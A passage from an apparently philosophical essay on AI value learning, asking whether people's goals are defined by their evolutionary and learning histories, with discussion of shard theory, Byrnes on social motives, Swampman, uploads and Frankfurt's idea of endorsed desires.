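As a test, they propose inferring goals from videos of people and other mammals separately, then comparing the results. A later paper in the same programme, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), acknowledges major controversies in the sciences the proposal relies on. In 2018, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* still presents the list of emotional systems as one possible way, among others, to divide up human values.

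Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, gives a reason to expect more from the third step than from the second. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope 2023) compares how much an animal learns in its life with how much a generation of selection can change. The animals of one generation together go through many billions of learning steps, but what they learned is lost when they die. Differences in how many offspring they leave only slightly alter the traits of the next generation.

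Pope's argument was about abilities. He claimed that human powers grew suddenly because culture began to preserve what individuals had learned, so this growth doesn't show that AI systems will make a similar leap. A reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, objects that parts of his account mislead readers about evolutionary history. But the contrast between the two amounts of learning doesn't depend on how culture began, and it seems to apply to goals as well. No one's genes contain a desire to finish a doctorate or to see Stockholm again, and Pope had argued in 2022 that learning within a lifetime is the better guide to how values form.

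Pope is one of the developers of shard theory, which holds that people build up their values by learning from fairly simple reward signals. In a discussion titled *Could you clarify what you mean by values not being "hack after evolutionary hack"?*, a defender contrasts this with the view that the genome specifies much of human value in complicated detail. If shard theory is right, an AI could learn the basic rewards from evolutionary history, but would need each person's own history to learn what those rewards had led her to value. Sweetness fits this picture well, but it is harder to say what simple signals would produce guilt, or the wish to be admired by people one will never meet.

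Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to learn how to make AI safe, has focused on social motives. He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, that issues innate rewards. Each brain learns its own way to represent the thought that a friend is in pain, so the genes can't specify in advance which pattern of activity should feel bad. In posts from 2025, Byrnes suggests that innate circuits instead respond to simpler signs of other people's feelings, and that this produces one kind of reward when people we care about seem happy and another when they seem to approve of us.

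If he is right, he has supplied part of the first step for motives that matter much more than sugar. However, his circuits are hypotheses, and nobody has tested them as de Araujo and colleagues tested the route from sugar to reward. They are also about present mechanisms. He uses evolution to constrain what genes could have built, so his work supports using history as evidence but is neutral on whether history makes a goal what it is.

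*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post from December 2025, gives evolution a larger role by proposing that evolutionary psychology, which explains minds by what selection favoured, should define the "human values" an AI works from. This is meant as an alternative to Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. The post argues that nobody can tell whether extrapolating people's wishes in this way would settle on a single answer, while an evolutionary theory would at least rest on established science. Such a theory could also explain when people are mistaken about what is good for them, for example in surroundings very unlike those in which they evolved.

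The post acknowledges that the evolved part of our values decides little. It says that our moral intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes, so some pairs have no ranking. Suppose our intuitions rank both A and B above C but don't compare A with B. An AI could then score A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0, or as 1, 2 and 0. Both sets of scores agree with every intuition, but an AI that maximised the first would always choose A over B, while one that maximised the second would always choose B over A.

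The idea that we can use evolution to identify people's mistakes is less convincing. The post's example is that eating enough sugar to die of diabetes is maladaptive, and therefore clearly a bad idea. But people have a reason to avoid diabetes whether or not it affects how many descendants they have. A couple who use contraception because they want no children are also acting maladaptively, and it would be absurd for an AI to tell them they had made a mistake.

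### Duplicates, copies and people without records

A newly formed Swampman would be a hard case for such an AI, since nothing has selected or reinforced his states. If history makes a goal what it is, the AI should report that he has no goals yet, even if he is reaching for a biscuit. If history is only evidence of goals, the AI can reason that Davidson likes biscuits and that Swampman, his physical duplicate, probably does too. Swampman doesn't share Davidson's past, but the AI can use it to infer how both of their brains now work.

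No one will ever meet Swampman. According to a comment on *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, if people did form by accident, nearly all of them would have nonsensical "memories". So if an AI met a man who seemed to come from nowhere but talked sense, it should suspect that he had an ordinary past or that somebody had made him.

Engineers may one day be able to scan a woman's brain and run a program that reproduces its workings, called an upload. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* holds that an upload would keep its evolved human motivations, whatever it was made of. Historical theories can arguably agree. Unlike Swampman, who resembles Davidson by coincidence, the upload would have its states because the woman had hers, and Millikan's definition of a direct function requires this kind of copying. So the upload's craving for sweet things could have the same function as the woman's,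 just as a gene has the same function after a cell copies it.

But the upload has no body to feed. On Millikan's theory, it might crave nourishment it can never get or use. On Dretske's, what it craves depends on what counts as a reward in the program. If the program simulates the tongue but not the gut, a sweet taste will reinforce the upload's behavior but glucose will not. A sensible AI would start with the woman's whole history as evidence about the upload, then allow for what the copying left out. If the woman and the upload then lived different lives, the AI would also have to keep separate records of what each had learned since.

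The most likely case in practice is a person whose past nobody knows, such as a woman who arrives at a hospital with no memory and no papers. On a historical theory, her desires are as definite as anyone else's, because she has a past even though the AI can't look it up. Human evolution would give the AI a weak starting point, for example that she probably likes sweet things and dislikes being alone. To learn anything more specific, it would have to ask her and watch what she did.

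Suppose that an exact duplicate of her forms by accident in the next bed. Both women say that they are thirsty and would like the window open, and the AI can't tell them apart by any test of their brains or behaviour. If having a goal requires a history, the duplicate doesn't want water or anything else. Yet it would be strange for the AI to give only the original woman a drink. As Papineau concluded about Swamppeople, what we owe the women seems to depend on the roles their states play, and those roles are the same in both.

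The comparison also suggests how an AI could find out whether the man who steps round puddles wants dry feet or clean shoes, when both goals fit his behaviour so far. It could offer him a choice between waterproof boots that will get muddy and covers that keep his shoes clean but let the water in. His choice would be informative even if he had no past at all. A teleosemanticist can say that the choice only reveals a goal his history had already fixed. But if his history favoured dry feet and he kept choosing the covers, knowing full well what they did, it is hard to see why an AI trying to help him should treat dry feet as his goal.

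### What selection favoured and what a person endorses

A person can also know exactly what she craves and wish she didn't crave it. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants to be free of that desire. We can say that a person *endorses* a desire when, on reflection, she is content to act on it. Frankfurt's addict doesn't endorse his craving, even though it may be his strongest desire.

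Whether someone endorses a desire depends little on whether it performs its biological function. Selection presumably favoured parental love because it led our ancestors to look after children who carried their genes. If so, a man's love for his adopted daughter does not perform that function, and he may know this and not care. An AI that treated his love as a misfire and tried to redirect it towards his nephews would have misunderstood him badly. Similarly, Yudkowsky likes the taste of chocolate, wishes it were less harmful, and would be happy if someone redesigned either the chocolate or his biochemistry.

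Learning where a desire came from can still change what people endorse. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that question whether we should trust our values, given their evolutionary origins. For example, someone might come to believe that her suspicion of foreigners exists because it helped ancestral groups compete for land. If she had taken it as insight into what foreigners are like, she now has a reason to doubt it. Dale and Saad argue that such debunking matters for AI alignment because it bears on which values we should want AI systems to have.

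Parental love, like suspicion of foreigners, has an evolutionary origin, but few parents would give it up on learning this. The difference seems to be that the suspicion rests on beliefs that its history makes doubtful, whereas love for a child doesn't depend on believing that it tracks some independent fact. So an AI could usefully tell people how their desires probably arose, but it would need to know their other beliefs and values to work out which desires they should reconsider.

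People can endorse different things even when their desires have the same selection history. A cyclist close to collapse after six hours on the road craves something sweet, and she is glad of the craving because she needs the energy. A man on a diet has the same craving but would rather have the taste without the energy. Both inherited it from the same distant ancestors, in whom it served the same function. An AI can find out which of them would prefer an artificial sweetener to sugar only from their current plans and what they have learned about their bodies.

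Learning histories can also make endorsement less trustworthy. Suppose a phone app has rewarded a teenager thousands of times for checking it, and she now says she is happy to spend five hours a day on it. An AI that knew this history might reasonably give her approval less weight than the cyclist's. But a teenager whose music teacher has praised her thousands of times may say the same about the violin, and the two records of reinforcement could look much alike. To treat the two teenagers differently, the AI would need some view about which ways of acquiring a desire respect the person who acquires it.
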